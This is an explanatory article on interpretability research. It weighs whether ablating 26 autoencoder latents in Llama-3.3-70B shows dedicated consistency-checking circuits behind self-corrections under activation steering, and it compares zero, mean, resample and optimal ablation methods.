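# Do language models contain dedicated consistency-checking circuits? What ablation evidence can show

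## What a consistency-checking circuit would be

Large language models sometimes break off in the middle of an answer, write that something is wrong and start again. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) recorded such a case in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. They asked the model to "Explain how to calculate probability" and, while it wrote, pushed its internal activity toward an unrelated topic, human body positions. The model began by saying that there are several ways to calculate probability, "depending on the position of the body". Under "standing position", it advised leaning forward with closed eyes and counting every "ting" or "zap" in the body. After describing a sitting position, it wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!", apologized and started again, this time describing probability as a branch of mathematics and explaining how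 to count outcomes. A second language model, acting as a judge, scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75. The researchers kept steering the model toward body positions during the second attempt, which still contained a stray reference to Snell's law, a law of optics.

A self-correction is any revision that a model makes to its own output during generation, whether or not it marks the revision in the text. An explicit restart is a self-correction that the model marks with words such as "wait, that's not right" and follows with a new attempt.

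The researchers also looked for the source of such restarts. They picked out 26 internal features of Llama-3.3-70B and found that switching them all off made explicit restarts about a quarter less frequent. Their preprint of February 2026 described this as "causal evidence for dedicated internal consistency-checking circuits", and *Introducing the AE Alignment Podcast*, an announcement by AE Studio, the company where most of the team works, repeated the phrase for a wider audience. The version that appeared at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, claimed only a causal contribution. The original phrase combines several separate claims, and an experiment can support one of them while leaving the others open.

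### The parts of a language model

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The surrounding software then picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The model's input therefore always includes its own earlier output along with the user's question, so it needs no special mechanism to access that output.

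Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that pass tokens through a stack of layers (80 in Llama-3.3-70B). Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one token position to another. A head assigns a weight to each position up to the current one and brings a weighted mixture of their information to the current position. Each layer also contains a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which transforms the information at each position separately.

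The residual stream connects the layers. It is a running vector, a long list of numbers, at each token position, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, write the step that a layer performs as follows, leaving out a rescaling operation:

h′ = h + Attn(h)

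h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the stream as it enters the layer, Attn(h) is the sum of the attention heads' outputs, and MLP(h′) is the MLP's output. Because each layer only adds to the stream, the stream at any depth equals the initial encoding of the tokens plus the outputs of all the components below. Researchers can therefore experiment on a single component by removing its output from the sum and letting the rest of the computation continue.

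Reading the stream is harder than adding to it because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for directions in the whole vector. To find them, they train a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites the activations at one layer as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each direction is called a latent, and its activation measures how strongly it is present at a given token. A latent usually also has a label, such as "enumerations of human body positions and poses", which people or other models write after looking at text on which the latent is active. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) warn in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that a good label predicts when a latent is active but does not show what the network does with it.

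Activation steering adds a chosen direction to the residual stream during generation to push the output toward a topic or trait. If d is the direction that belongs to a latent and b is the strength of the push, the stream h becomes h + b·d at every generated token. Hodgeson (2026), in *Endogenous Steering Resistance*, an essay on AE Studio's website, compares this to constantly whispering an unrelated thought into the model's mind. The comparison correctly conveys that the intervention is persistent, but it also implies that something in the model might notice the intervention, which is disputed.

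Ablation does the opposite and removes a component's contribution. For a latent with activation f, McKenzie and colleagues subtracted f·d from the stream, so later layers received the stream without that latent's contribution. Other forms of ablation replace the component's value with an average or with its value on a different input, and the choice can change the result.

### Behaviour, computation and component

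An explicit restart is a behaviour visible in the text. The judge model in the Llama study counted restarts by looking for phrases such as "let me try again", without using any information about the network's internals.

A consistency check is a computation that compares what the model has produced with what someone asked or stated, and its result affects what comes next. Suppose a latent is active whenever a text describes people standing and sitting. It would be active in the runaway answer about probability, and an experimenter might mistake it for a consistency check. But it would be just as active in a good answer to a question about yoga, because it detects a topic and doesn't compare the answer with the question. A component that performed the check would have to respond differently to the same description of body positions, depending on whether the question was about probability or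 yoga.

A component is a part of the network, which can be an attention head, an MLP or, at a finer grain, a latent. A circuit is a set of components and the connections between them that together carry out a behaviour. Barez and colleagues define it as a subgraph of the model's computational graph, where the nodes are components or features and the edges are the flow of information between them. A list of latents without the connections is therefore not a circuit. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that identifying a complete circuit usually means tracing information across several layers, whereas they had latents from only one.

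These three things do not always occur together. A check may run without causing a restart if its result only shifts the next few words back toward the question, and McKenzie and colleagues say their count misses such silent corrections. A restart may also occur without any check of the answer, since a model trained on enough text full of "wait" and "actually" could produce those words as readily after sound sentences as after bad ones. When the team trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, on artificial examples of self-correction, the model restarted more often, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed about the same. One explanation they offer is that the training taught the model to restart without teaching it to monitor its answers.

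A computation also doesn't need its own dedicated components. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) compared the circuits for two tasks: naming the person who receives something, and giving the colour of an object in a list. About 78 per cent of the attention heads in the circuits were common to both. If two simple tasks share that many heads, components used mostly for other things could easily work together to compare an answer with its question.

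### A restart from text prediction alone

A language model can correct itself partway through an answer without having a component dedicated to checking its output. It learns to predict text that people wrote, and transcripts, forum posts and worked solutions contain many passages in which someone makes a mistake, says so and starts over. Suppose the model's answer to a probability question includes advice to count zaps while leaning forward. A correction is a plausible continuation, so a good predictor gives it some probability. On most runs, the software picks a different token and the nonsense continues. Occasionally it picks "Wait", which becomes part of the input, and the most natural text to follow is an admission of error and then a proper answer.

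There is evidence that models learn the necessary skill from ordinary text prediction. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) examined OLMo-2 models saved at successive points in pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns by predicting text. Later versions were better at explicitly pointing out errors in the reasoning they were shown. On one task, the models could point out errors well before they could correct them. The word "Wait," alone had part of the effect of telling the model outright that the earlier reasoning contained a mistake.

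The appeal to text prediction removes the reason for assuming that a consistency check has its own machinery, but the model may still perform such a check. A network that gives "Wait" a higher probability after nonsense than after a sound explanation must register the difference somehow, and that may well involve comparing the answer with the question. It might do this with the same machinery that lets it predict how a teacher will react to a muddled essay, or how one character in a story will correct another. The lay summary of *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* comes close to this view of the restart, saying that the model often restarts because it has read its own off-topic text. It adds that ordinary text continuation cannot fully explain why the model then stays on topic.

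### Five claims about a component

Suppose, then, that an experimenter removes a component and restarts become rarer. Joshi and colleagues discuss a parallel case, the refusal of harmful requests, with the help of the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between observing a correlation, intervening, and asking what would have happened in a particular instance. If changing the activations at some layer changes how often a model refuses, they argue, a researcher may say that intervening there affects refusal under the conditions of the test. The result does not entitle anyone to say that *the* mechanism of refusal sits in that layer. For restarts, the possible conclusions form a ladder of five claims:

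1. The component contributes to the behaviour. Removing it changes how often restarts occur.
2. The behaviour needs the component. This adds that restarts stop without it, so that no other route produces them.
3. The component suffices to produce the behaviour. This adds that its activity can bring about a restart without help from whatever else normally prompts one.
4. The component does little else. This adds that the restart is its main business, so that removing it leaves unrelated abilities more or less intact.
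5. The component computes the comparison. This adds an account of what it does: it takes in both the request and the output, and passes on whether they fit.

Calling a set of components a "dedicated consistency-checking circuit" means claiming that they compute the comparison and do little else. If ablating them reduces the number of restarts, that supports the weaker claim that they contribute to restarts. The other two claims need further evidence.

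Definitions of necessity vary in the literature. Barez and colleagues call a circuit causally necessary if removing it degrades the behaviour. A circuit whose removal cuts restarts by a quarter would meet that standard, but on the ladder it counts as a contribution because three quarters of the restarts survive. Their test for sufficiency is stricter. The experimenter replaces everything outside the circuit with activations from a different input and checks whether the circuit still reproduces the behaviour. They report that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explain 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in a behaviour.

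According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, ablation suggests that a feature is necessary on the range of inputs tested, while steering suggests that it is sufficient in a particular context. Both interventions can put the network into states that it would not reach by itself, so an effect may be partly due to the unusual state.

The ladder is ordered roughly by how much an investigator has to show, but its rungs do not form a chain of logical implications. If a network had two interchangeable detectors, each would be sufficient for a restart and neither would be necessary, so removing one might change very little. A modest ablation effect is therefore compatible with a dedicated checker that has a backup, and equally compatible with no checker at all. For example, a component that registers the end of a sentence might contribute to restarts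 because a restart normally opens a new sentence.

Strong ablation effects can also be misleading. Cutting a building's power silences its fire alarm, even though the wiring doesn't detect smoke. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) found a similar pattern in language models when they compared circuits for six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions. For most tasks, removing the task's circuit of attention heads and MLPs did more damage than removing a random set of components of the same size and type. But removing a different task's circuit did about as much damage on average.

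## The ablation experiment on Llama-3.3-70B

Llama-3.3-70B hardly ever restarts its answers to everyday questions without steering, so McKenzie and colleagues had to provoke restarts before they could test what makes them rarer. They wrote 38 questions that ask for an explanation or instructions, such as how to add two fractions, darn a sock or fold a fitted sheet. In 7,892 trials without steering, spread over several models, they found no restarts, and the judge gave the answers an average of 90.9 out of 100. This puts the true restart rate below about 0.04 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Even if only a fifth of the trials came from the 70B model, its rate would be below about 0.2 per cent. Steering therefore caused practically all the restarts in the ablation experiment.

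### Provoking and counting restarts

For each trial, the team steered the model with a randomly chosen latent. They excluded the 100 latents most active in the model's normal answers to the question, since these might be relevant to it. They also excluded latents with abstract labels, because models struggle to recognize the effects of steering with them as abnormal. The label "Hawaiian tourism itinerary descriptions" is concrete enough to pass this filter, but one about rejecting a request diplomatically is not.

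Weak steering changes almost nothing, and strong steering produces repetitive nonsense from which the model doesn't recover. McKenzie and colleagues therefore calibrated the strength separately for each latent so that the judge gave first attempts an average score of 30 out of 100, although most individual attempts either stayed largely on topic or derailed completely. In a side experiment, they applied the same strength to all latents and varied it in ten steps. The share of responses with a restart peaked at 2.7 per cent, at a strength slightly below the calibrated threshold, and was lower on either side. With individual calibration it reached 7.4 per cent. Restarts thus depend on a narrow range of steering strengths, and anything that effectively strengthens or weakens the steering could change how many occur.

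The judge, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku, received the question, the response and the label of the steering latent. The researchers told it to count only announced restarts as new attempts, not elaboration or repetition. It scored each attempt from 0 to 100 for how well it answered the question and avoided the steering topic. The multi-attempt rate is the share of responses in which the judge found at least one restart. The ESR (endogenous steering resistance) rate is the share of all responses that contain a restart and whose last attempt scored higher than the first.

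Five judge models from four companies graded a sample of 1,000 responses, and any two of them agreed 90 to 96 per cent of the time on whether a response contained several attempts. The sample deliberately included many restarts, so agreement on ordinary responses may differ. This much disagreement matters because the effect is about two percentage points. But if the judge makes the same mistakes with and without the ablation, those mistakes will mostly obscure a difference. They could create one only if the ablation changed the model's wording in a way that affected the judge.

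Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4 per cent of steered responses, and about half the restarts led to a better answer, which gives an ESR rate of 3.8 per cent. The four smaller models in the study restarted in at most 1.2 per cent of responses, too few for a comparable ablation experiment. Steering the 70B model with directions from Wikipedia text gave an ESR rate of 3.6 per cent, so the behaviour doesn't depend on steering with the autoencoder's directions.

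### Choosing the 26 latents

The team chose which latents to remove in a separate procedure without steering. They had the model answer each of the 38 questions once, then shuffled the answers so that each was paired with the wrong question. A search tool from Goodfire, the company that trained the autoencoder, returned 26 latents whose activity differed between the matched and shuffled pairs.

With shuffling, every answer appears once under its own question and once under another, so a latent that merely responds to fractions or bed linen should be about equally active in both sets. The sets differ in whether question and answer fit together, which a consistency check has to detect. This kind of search could therefore in principle distinguish a consistency checker from a topic detector.

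However, the shuffled text is unlike the text in which restarts happen. Each answer was fluent throughout but paired with the wrong question. None drifted away from its topic partway through, and the model never started over. A latent could activate on the mismatch without contributing to restarts, and the search could miss a latent that helps produce restarts because nothing in these texts would activate it. The search also used only 38 answers to choose from a very large set of latents. The index numbers of the chosen latents run past 61,000, and according to Goodfire about 121 latents are active at a time. With so many candidates, some will differ between two small sets of text by chance.

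McKenzie and colleagues published each latent's average activity on off-topic and on-topic text, and Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of the values. A positive d means the latent is more active on off-topic text. Dots mark labels that are cut short in the published list.

| Label of the latent | Off-topic | On-topic | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical term definition transitions | 0.055 | 0.007 | 0.85 |
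| Formal acknowledgments sections in… | 0.026 | 0.007 | 0.83 |
| Document structure and formatting tokens | 0.045 | 0.005 | 0.81 |
| Syntactical sugar in technical… | 0.006 | 0.002 | 0.67 |
| End of complete thought or statement | 0.013 | 0.006 | 0.54 |
| Assistant maintaining incorrect position… | 0.016 | 0.005 | 0.51 |
| The assistant needs to express… | 0.026 | 0.005 | 0.45 |
| Technical explanation flow with… | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.41 |
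| Hesitation and uncertainty markers in… | 0.020 | 0.008 | 0.41 |
| Auxiliary verbs forming perfect tenses… | 0.002 | 0.0005 | 0.38 |
| Transitions between items in lists… | 0.0010 | 0.0003 | 0.35 |
| Text should be formatted as a structured… | 0.009 | 0.004 | 0.32 |
| The assistant needs clarification or is… | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.31 |
| Syntactical sugar in programming… | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.26 |
| Formatting tokens that structure… | 0.019 | 0.015 | 0.24 |
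| Paragraph breaks for qualification and… | 0.0009 | 0.0005 | 0.17 |
| System header temporal context markers | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.04 |
| System message temporal metadata… | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.03 |
| Sarcastic backtracking after provocative… | 0.023 | 0.024 | −0.01 |
| Expressions of dismay or realizing… | 0.002 | 0.003 | −0.06 |
| The assistant should use an external… | 0.005 | 0.007 | −0.10 |
| The assistant needs to correct or… | 0.013 | 0.018 | −0.17 |
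| End of message token in chat format | 0 | 0.00002 | −0.20 |
| The assistant is being stubborn or… | 0.000001 | 0.00007 | −0.26 |
| The assistant is positioning itself as… | 0.007 | 0.012 | −0.27 |
| Assistant response needs termination… | 0.00009 | 0.012 | −0.76 |

Only 18 of the 26 latents are more active on off-topic text, and for four of those the difference is not statistically significant. The other eight are more active on on-topic text, three of them only slightly. The last latent in the list is about 130 times as active on on-topic text as on off-topic text. Hodgeson's statement that the features "activated more strongly on these mismatches" therefore fits about two thirds of the set. Few of the automatically generated labels mention relevance to a question.

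### Removing them

During steered generation, the researchers held all 26 latents at zero and compared the restarts with those in the steered baseline. As a control, they ablated three random sets of 26 latents, matched to the chosen ones for how often and how strongly they activated in unsteered text. The control runs used the same questions and random seeds as the targeted ablation.

| Condition | Responses | First-attempt score | Multi-attempt rate | ESR rate |
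|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering only | 4,877 | 26.3 | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| Steering, 26 chosen latents removed | 4,875 | 27.4 | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| Steering, 26 random latents removed (three sets) | 14,450 | 27.1 | 7.9% | 4.2% |

Ablation lowered the multi-attempt rate by 1.9 percentage points. The number of responses containing a restart fell by about a quarter, from about 361 to about 268. The share of restarts that improved the answer was about 51 per cent in both conditions. The latents thus affected whether the model started again, but had little or no effect on whether a restart improved the answer.

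First attempts scored about one point higher with the latents removed. If the ablation had made the steering much less effective, the model would have had less to correct, and first attempts should have scored much higher. The random ablations raised the score by nearly as much without reducing restarts, so the small change in the average is unlikely to explain the drop in restarts. However, because most scores are either very low or fairly high, the average could still hide shifts in individual answers.

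McKenzie and colleagues don't state which layer they used for the ablation, giving only a formula for an unspecified layer. Goodfire trained the autoencoder on layer 50 of the model's 80 layers, but McKenzie and colleagues applied the steering at layer 33. They found that steering there gave clearer restarts, and Hodgeson reports that responses were far less coherent when the team steered at layer 50. The researchers suspect that steering at an earlier layer leaves the model more layers in which to process and perhaps correct the effect. They acknowledge that choosing a layer for its favourable results could introduce bias, though they chose it before the main ablation experiments.

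The choice of layer affects what the result means. At layer 50, the autoencoder receives the kind of activity Goodfire trained it on, and the ablation removes the 26 latents after the steering has passed through 17 layers. At layer 33, the autoencoder would receive activity from a different stage of the computation, so its 26 readings might not correspond to the latents the search had found, and their labels would be even less reliable. A drop in restarts would be a causal effect in either case, but at layer 33 it would be hard to say what the researchers had removed.

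### How firm the difference is

A standard way to compare two rates is to ask how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, n₁ and n₂ the numbers of responses, and p the rate in both groups together, the test statistic is

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

For the multi-attempt rate, p is 6.45 per cent and the denominator, the standard error, is 0.50 percentage points. The gap of 1.9 points gives a z of 3.8, and chance would produce a gap at least this large about once in 7,500 experiments. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall runs from 0.9 to 2.9 points. The ablation removed between 13 and 36 per cent of all restarts. For the ESR rate, z is 2.8, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.006.

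These figures overstate the certainty because the formula treats the responses as independent. The 4,877 baseline responses came from 38 questions, an average of about 128 each, and responses under the same steering latent are also likely to resemble one another. A question that produces many restarts in both conditions raises both rates and largely drops out of the difference. But the effect of the ablation may also vary. If it removed most of the restarts under a few steering latents and none under the rest, the result would depend heavily on which latents the team happened to draw, and the number of responses would be little evidence of how well the result carried over to other latents.

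Measuring the size of this problem requires the individual responses, not just the published rates. If the variation doubled the variance of the difference, z would fall to 2.7, which is still fairly strong evidence. If it quadrupled the variance, z would be 1.9 and just miss the usual 5 per cent threshold. Repeatedly resampling whole questions and whole steering latents would show how much the variation matters, but McKenzie and colleagues give only error bars that assume independent responses.

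The random control tests whether removing any 26 latents of similar activity would disturb the model enough to suppress restarts. On average, it didn't. The restart rate with random latents removed was half a point above the baseline, a difference well within chance. Compared response by response, the targeted and random ablations differed by far more than chance would explain (z = 5.6).

However, the researchers tested only three random sets and report their results together. If the chosen 26 were no more special than a random set, they would still have a one in four chance of giving the lowest rate of the four sets. The size of the gap makes that explanation less plausible, but without separate results for each set, we can't tell how much random sets vary. It would have been better to divide the 14,450 responses among several dozen random sets.

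McKenzie and colleagues matched the random latents on unsteered text but ablated latents on steered text, where the chosen ones may behave differently. In 146 responses with a successful restart, the 26 chosen latents were on average 4.4 times as active in the off-topic part as in 50 responses that answered correctly from the start. Subtracting a latent's contribution changes more when the latent is more active. The targeted ablation may therefore have removed more from the residual stream than the random ones did, and some of its larger effect could be due to this larger disturbance. A control matched for activity during steering would rule this out.

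The same recordings are weaker evidence for a checking role than they may appear. The activity of the 26 latents starts to fall before the correction appears, and afterwards stays at about twice the level in the comparison responses. McKenzie and colleagues consider this pattern consistent with the latents' causal role. But they compared answers that went off topic with answers that didn't, and they had chosen these latents for responding to that kind of difference. Connecting the activity with restarts would require comparing answers that went off topic and restarted with answers that went equally far off topic and carried on.

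### New prompts and the two parts of the set

McKenzie and colleagues used the same 38 questions to find the latents and to measure the effect of removing them, which they recognized could inflate the result. The ICML version therefore adds a test on 20 new questions. The researchers also ablated the 18 latents with a positive d and the 8 with a negative d separately. The restart counts in the following table are calculated from the published percentages.

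| Condition | Responses | Restarts | Multi-attempt rate | ESR rate | Fall in ESR rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 239 | 23 | 9.6% | 5.0% | – |
| 18 latents with positive d | 239 | 13 | 5.4% | 3.3% | 34% |
| 8 latents with negative d | 240 | 11 | 4.6% | 2.9% | 42% |
| All 26 latents | 238 | 14 | 5.9% | 3.8% | 24% |

All three ablations lowered both rates, which agrees with the main experiment, but the counts are very small. Removing all 26 latents reduced the number of responses with restarts from 23 to 14. The same test as before gives a z of 1.5 and a p-value of about 0.13, and the 95 per cent interval runs from a fall of 8.5 points to a rise of 1. For the ESR rate, the count fell from about 12 responses to 9, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about half the time.

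If removing the latents cuts restarts by a quarter, as the earlier result suggests, an experiment with 239 responses per condition would reach the 5 per cent significance threshold only about one time in six. Detecting that effect four times out of five would take roughly 2,100 responses per condition. The results on the new questions point in the same direction as the main result, but they support it only weakly and are not an independent replication.

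In the ICML version, the researchers report a reduction of "30–45%", and beside the table they apply that range to the ESR rate for all three ablations. The two partial sets fall within it, but ablating the full set of 26, which the main experiment used, lowered the ESR rate from 5.0 to 3.8 per cent, a cut of 24 per cent. The range doesn't fit the multi-attempt rate either, where the cuts are 44, 52 and 39 per cent. The 24 per cent cut is close to the 27 per cent in the main experiment, so the correction doesn't weaken the underlying claim.

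The separate ablations make it harder to interpret the 26 latents as off-topic detectors. Removing the 8 latents that are not more active on off-topic text reduced restarts at least as much as removing the 18 that are. If the latents were off-topic detectors, the 18 should account for most of the reduction, and removing the 8 should make little difference. McKenzie and colleagues call the result unexpected for a clean detector.

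Restarts fell when the 8 latents were held at zero, which makes it hard to rescue the idea by supposing that these latents signal that the answer is still on topic and that the model restarts when the signal disappears. If that were right, holding them at zero would imitate a departure from the topic and should produce more restarts. Oddly, removing all 26 latents also had less effect than removing either part. But the counts of 13, 11 and 14 are too close to rank, and the result for the 8 latents has a probability of about 0.03 before correcting for the three comparisons. A larger experiment might find that the 8 latents have no effect. The current evidence gives no reason to prefer the off-topic latents as the source of the effect.

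### The claim before and after review

McKenzie and colleagues based the claim of "dedicated" checking circuits in their February 2026 abstract on the 25 per cent reduction in restarts. In their abstract for ICLR 2026, another machine-learning conference, they described the latents as "causally linked to ESR" and did not mention circuits. In the ICML version, they report the same reduction but "claim only that ablating this set causally reduces explicit self-correction".

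After feedback from reviewers, they also renamed the latents from "off-topic detectors" to "self-correction-associated latents", because automatic labels are often unreliable and about half of the latents did not show the pattern that the old name implied. The old name still appears in some figures and in the code, and the researchers ask readers not to infer a function from it. On the project's website, McKenzie and colleagues still say that they "found circuits that drive the behavior", and the citation there has the subtitle "Evidence for Internal Consistency Monitoring in Llama-3.3-70B", which is no longer in the published paper's title.

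The abstract of the ICML version still describes the two controls as "supporting specificity". This is reasonable if it means that removing these latents has more effect than removing random ones. But the controls don't show that the latents are specific to restarts, because neither was used to test what else the latents do.

The ablation has also become less central to the paper. The researchers found that off-topic text often prompts a restart even without steering, so they now regard the model's ability to stay on topic afterwards as the main thing to explain. The ablation changed how often the model restarted but left the success rate of those restarts about the same. It therefore mostly affected the part of the behaviour that the researchers consider largely a response to the text.

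The experiment supports only the first of the five claims on the ladder, that these latents contribute to explicit restarts, at least for this model under this kind of steering. It doesn't show that restarts need them, since about 268 responses restarted with all 26 held at zero. Hodgeson treats the remaining 73 per cent of successful restarts as unexplained and concludes that detection is spread far beyond these features. That is possible, but those restarts could equally come from processes that involve no detection.

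McKenzie and colleagues only ablated the latents, so they did not test whether activating them is enough to cause a restart. That would require increasing the latents' activity in a model that is answering well and seeing whether it starts over. The experiment also did not establish that the latents do little else. The only evidence on that point is the nearly unchanged first-attempt score, which comes from answers that steering had already brought down to about 26 out of 100. If the ablation damaged the model's ability to organize an explanation or end a paragraph, the damage might hardly show in such answers. It would be more likely to show in unsteered answers, which normally score around 90.

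The way the team found the latents gives some support to the claim that they compare the answer with the question, because the matched and shuffled pairs differed only in whether the question and answer belonged together. But eight of the latents were more active on matched pairs, and removing only those eight also made restarts rarer.

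## What setting an activation to zero does

Removing the 26 chosen latents from Llama-3.3-70B made restarts rarer, but removing 26 random ones did not. Removing the chosen latents took away whatever information they carried, but it also changed the residual stream that later layers received, and an unusual residual stream can itself alter a network's behaviour. Either change could have made restarts rarer, and how much each contributes depends largely on the value the experimenter substitutes for the original activation.

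### Four replacement values

Let c(x) be the output of a component on input x, and let M(x, v) be the model's output on x when an experimenter sets that component to the value v. The common forms of ablation all compute M(x, v) and differ only in the choice of v. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, describe three established choices and add a fourth:

| Ablation | Replacement value v | Question it answers |
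|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | What happens if the component writes nothing? |
| Mean | E[c(X′)], its average over a set of inputs | What happens if it writes the same typical value whatever the text? |
| Resample | c(x′), its value on a randomly drawn input x′ | What happens if it responds to some other text? |
| Optimal | v* = argmin_v E[L(M(X, v), M(X))] | How well could the model do without information from it? |

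In the last row, M(X) is the intact model's output, and L measures how much the modified output differs from it. No formula gives v* directly, so Li and Janson start from the average and improve it by gradient descent, in small steps that each reduce L.

Mean and resample ablation remove only the information that varies across the chosen inputs, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders explain in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024). Suppose every input is an unfinished sentence whose next word is a name. A component that signals "a name comes next" does so on all of them, so the signal is part of the average and survives mean ablation, but zero ablation removes it. Zero ablation is therefore better for studying how the model settles on a name at all, and mean ablation is better for studying how it picks the right one.

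The choice of ablation method can change which circuit counts as correct. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer whose weights came from compiling a program instead of training. At each position, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. This connection is part of the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys the position information, but not under resample ablation, which replaces the connection's value with an identical one from another input. Three automatic search methods based on resampling had earlier seemed to miss part of the true circuit, but they recovered it perfectly once the researchers also used resampling to define it.

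The same ambiguity affects restarts. One of the 26 latents is labeled "End of complete thought or statement". If the label is right, zeroing the latent removes a signal that a sentence has ended, and that alone might make restarts rarer. Replacing its value with one from the end of another sentence would keep that signal and remove only what distinguished this sentence end from others. If restarts still became rarer, the latent would look much more relevant to error checking.

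### Why zero is arbitrary for a neuron or a head

Training does not force the output of a neuron or an attention head to centre on zero. A head might, for example, always add between 9 and 11 units along some direction, 10 on average, with only the deviation from 10 depending on the text. The later layers were trained on a residual stream that contains those units. Mean ablation removes all the head's information and shifts the stream by at most 1 unit. Zero ablation removes the same information but shifts the stream by 9 to 11 units, to a point that no training text produced. If the model then fails, the lost information may have contributed little to the failure.

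Li and Janson divide the effect of setting an activation to zero into deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information about the input. Spoofing is when the replacement value introduces misleading information. That value may lead later layers to process the input as if it were a different one, or it may conflict with the rest of the residual stream in a way that never occurred in training.

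Optimal ablation minimizes spoofing by replacing the component's activation with the constant v* that gives the lowest average loss. Let g(v) be the average loss over inputs when the replacement is a fixed value v. Zero and mean ablation each use one particular v. Resample ablation draws v at random, independently of the input, so its loss is an average of g(v) over many values. None of the three can therefore have a lower loss than g(v*). All four methods remove everything the component conveys about the input, so any loss above g(v*) comes from the replacement value and not from the missing information.

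In GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, this extra loss made up most of the effect of zeroing a component. Li and Janson used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". They ablated each attention head and MLP in turn. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1 per cent of the loss under zero ablation, 33.0 per cent of the loss under mean ablation and 17.7 per cent of the loss under resample ablation. So spoofing caused almost nine tenths of the damage from zeroing the median component. The true share may be higher, because even the best constant can cause small errors in the later layers.

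Zero ablation also ranked the components differently from counterfactual ablation, which Li and Janson used as the reference. Counterfactual ablation replaces a component's value with its value on the same sentence with other names, leaving most of the context intact. The rank correlation with the reference was 0.59 for zero ablation, about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation, and 0.91 for optimal ablation. Someone who used zero ablation to find the most important heads would therefore get a noticeably different list.

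These results concern prediction loss, which spoofing can only increase above its value under the best constant. But a disturbance could change a restart count in either direction, lowering it by making the model less fluent or raising it by making the text stranger. We therefore cannot tell from the direction of the change which part of the effect we are seeing.

### How much the choice matters in practice

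Early comparisons found large differences. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) studies activation patching, which copies a component's activation from one run of the model into another. The model runs on a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", then on a corrupted version, and then on the corrupted version with one component's original activation restored. If the answer "Paris" returns, the component matters. The paper compares two ways of corrupting the prompt: adding strong random noise to the representation of "The Eiffel Tower", and replacing those words with "The Colosseum".

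In GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak of importance in the MLPs around layer 16. With the replacement words the peak was barely visible, and across settings it was two to five times higher with noise. Noise also made one attention head appear to harm the model on a task where earlier work had found that it helps. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the layers' normal workings by giving them inputs unlike any in training. But they don't dismiss the results from noise, and on some arithmetic tasks the replacement method gave the sharper peak. Their study shows the same problem, that an unnatural input can change which parts of a model look important, although it did not compare zero with mean ablation.

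Miller and colleagues tested how well a published circuit in GPT-2 accounts for the task of completing a sentence with the right name. The usual method keeps the circuit, ablates everything else and measures how much of the model's preference for the right name is left:

faithfulness = 100 × (F_right − F_wrong) / (M_right − M_wrong)

Here F and M are the scores that the ablated and the full model give to the two names. The circuit's discoverers had reported 87 per cent. Miller and colleagues varied details such as whether to use mean or resample ablation, whether to ablate whole components or single connections, and whether to ablate at every token. The result for the same circuit ranged from below zero to above 100 per cent. Even with a fixed method, it varied widely between sentences.

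Zeroing can also make a circuit look larger than it is. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) tried to cut a model down to the parts that a single task needs. With zero ablation, the reduced model needed more components to perform well than it did with mean ablation. The paper's explanation is that zeroing an irrelevant component can disturb relevant ones later in the model, which makes the irrelevant component seem necessary.

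A more recent comparison is more favorable to zero ablation. Li and Subramani repeated their circuit experiments on models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, using mean ablation instead of zero ablation. Across pairs of tasks, the drops in accuracy under the two methods had a correlation of 0.97 for circuits of heads and MLPs, and 0.80 to 0.86 for circuits of single neurons. Their main conclusions held under both methods. The two methods differed most in two Llama models with 3 billion parameters, where one type of neuron circuit seemed about a fifth to a quarter less necessary under mean ablation.

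The two sets of findings are compatible. Li and Janson removed one component at a time and measured small changes in the output probabilities. Li and Subramani removed whole circuits and counted wrong answers, a coarser measure on which both methods do heavy damage. Because the methods agree, zeros alone are unlikely to have produced the result, but both methods could still be disturbing the network. The Llama ablation is closer to Li and Janson's case, since its effect was only about two percentage points.

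### Activations outside the normal range

Work from 2025 and 2026 has examined the disturbance directly. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, use simple geometry to show how combining natural values can give an unnatural result. Suppose all of a network's normal activations lie on or inside a circle of radius r centred on the origin. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) are on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and so outside the circle. Both coordinates have values that occur in normal use, but never together.

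They also tested three common techniques in real networks, including replacing a layer's activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them. All three moved the activations further from the natural distribution than chance variation would.

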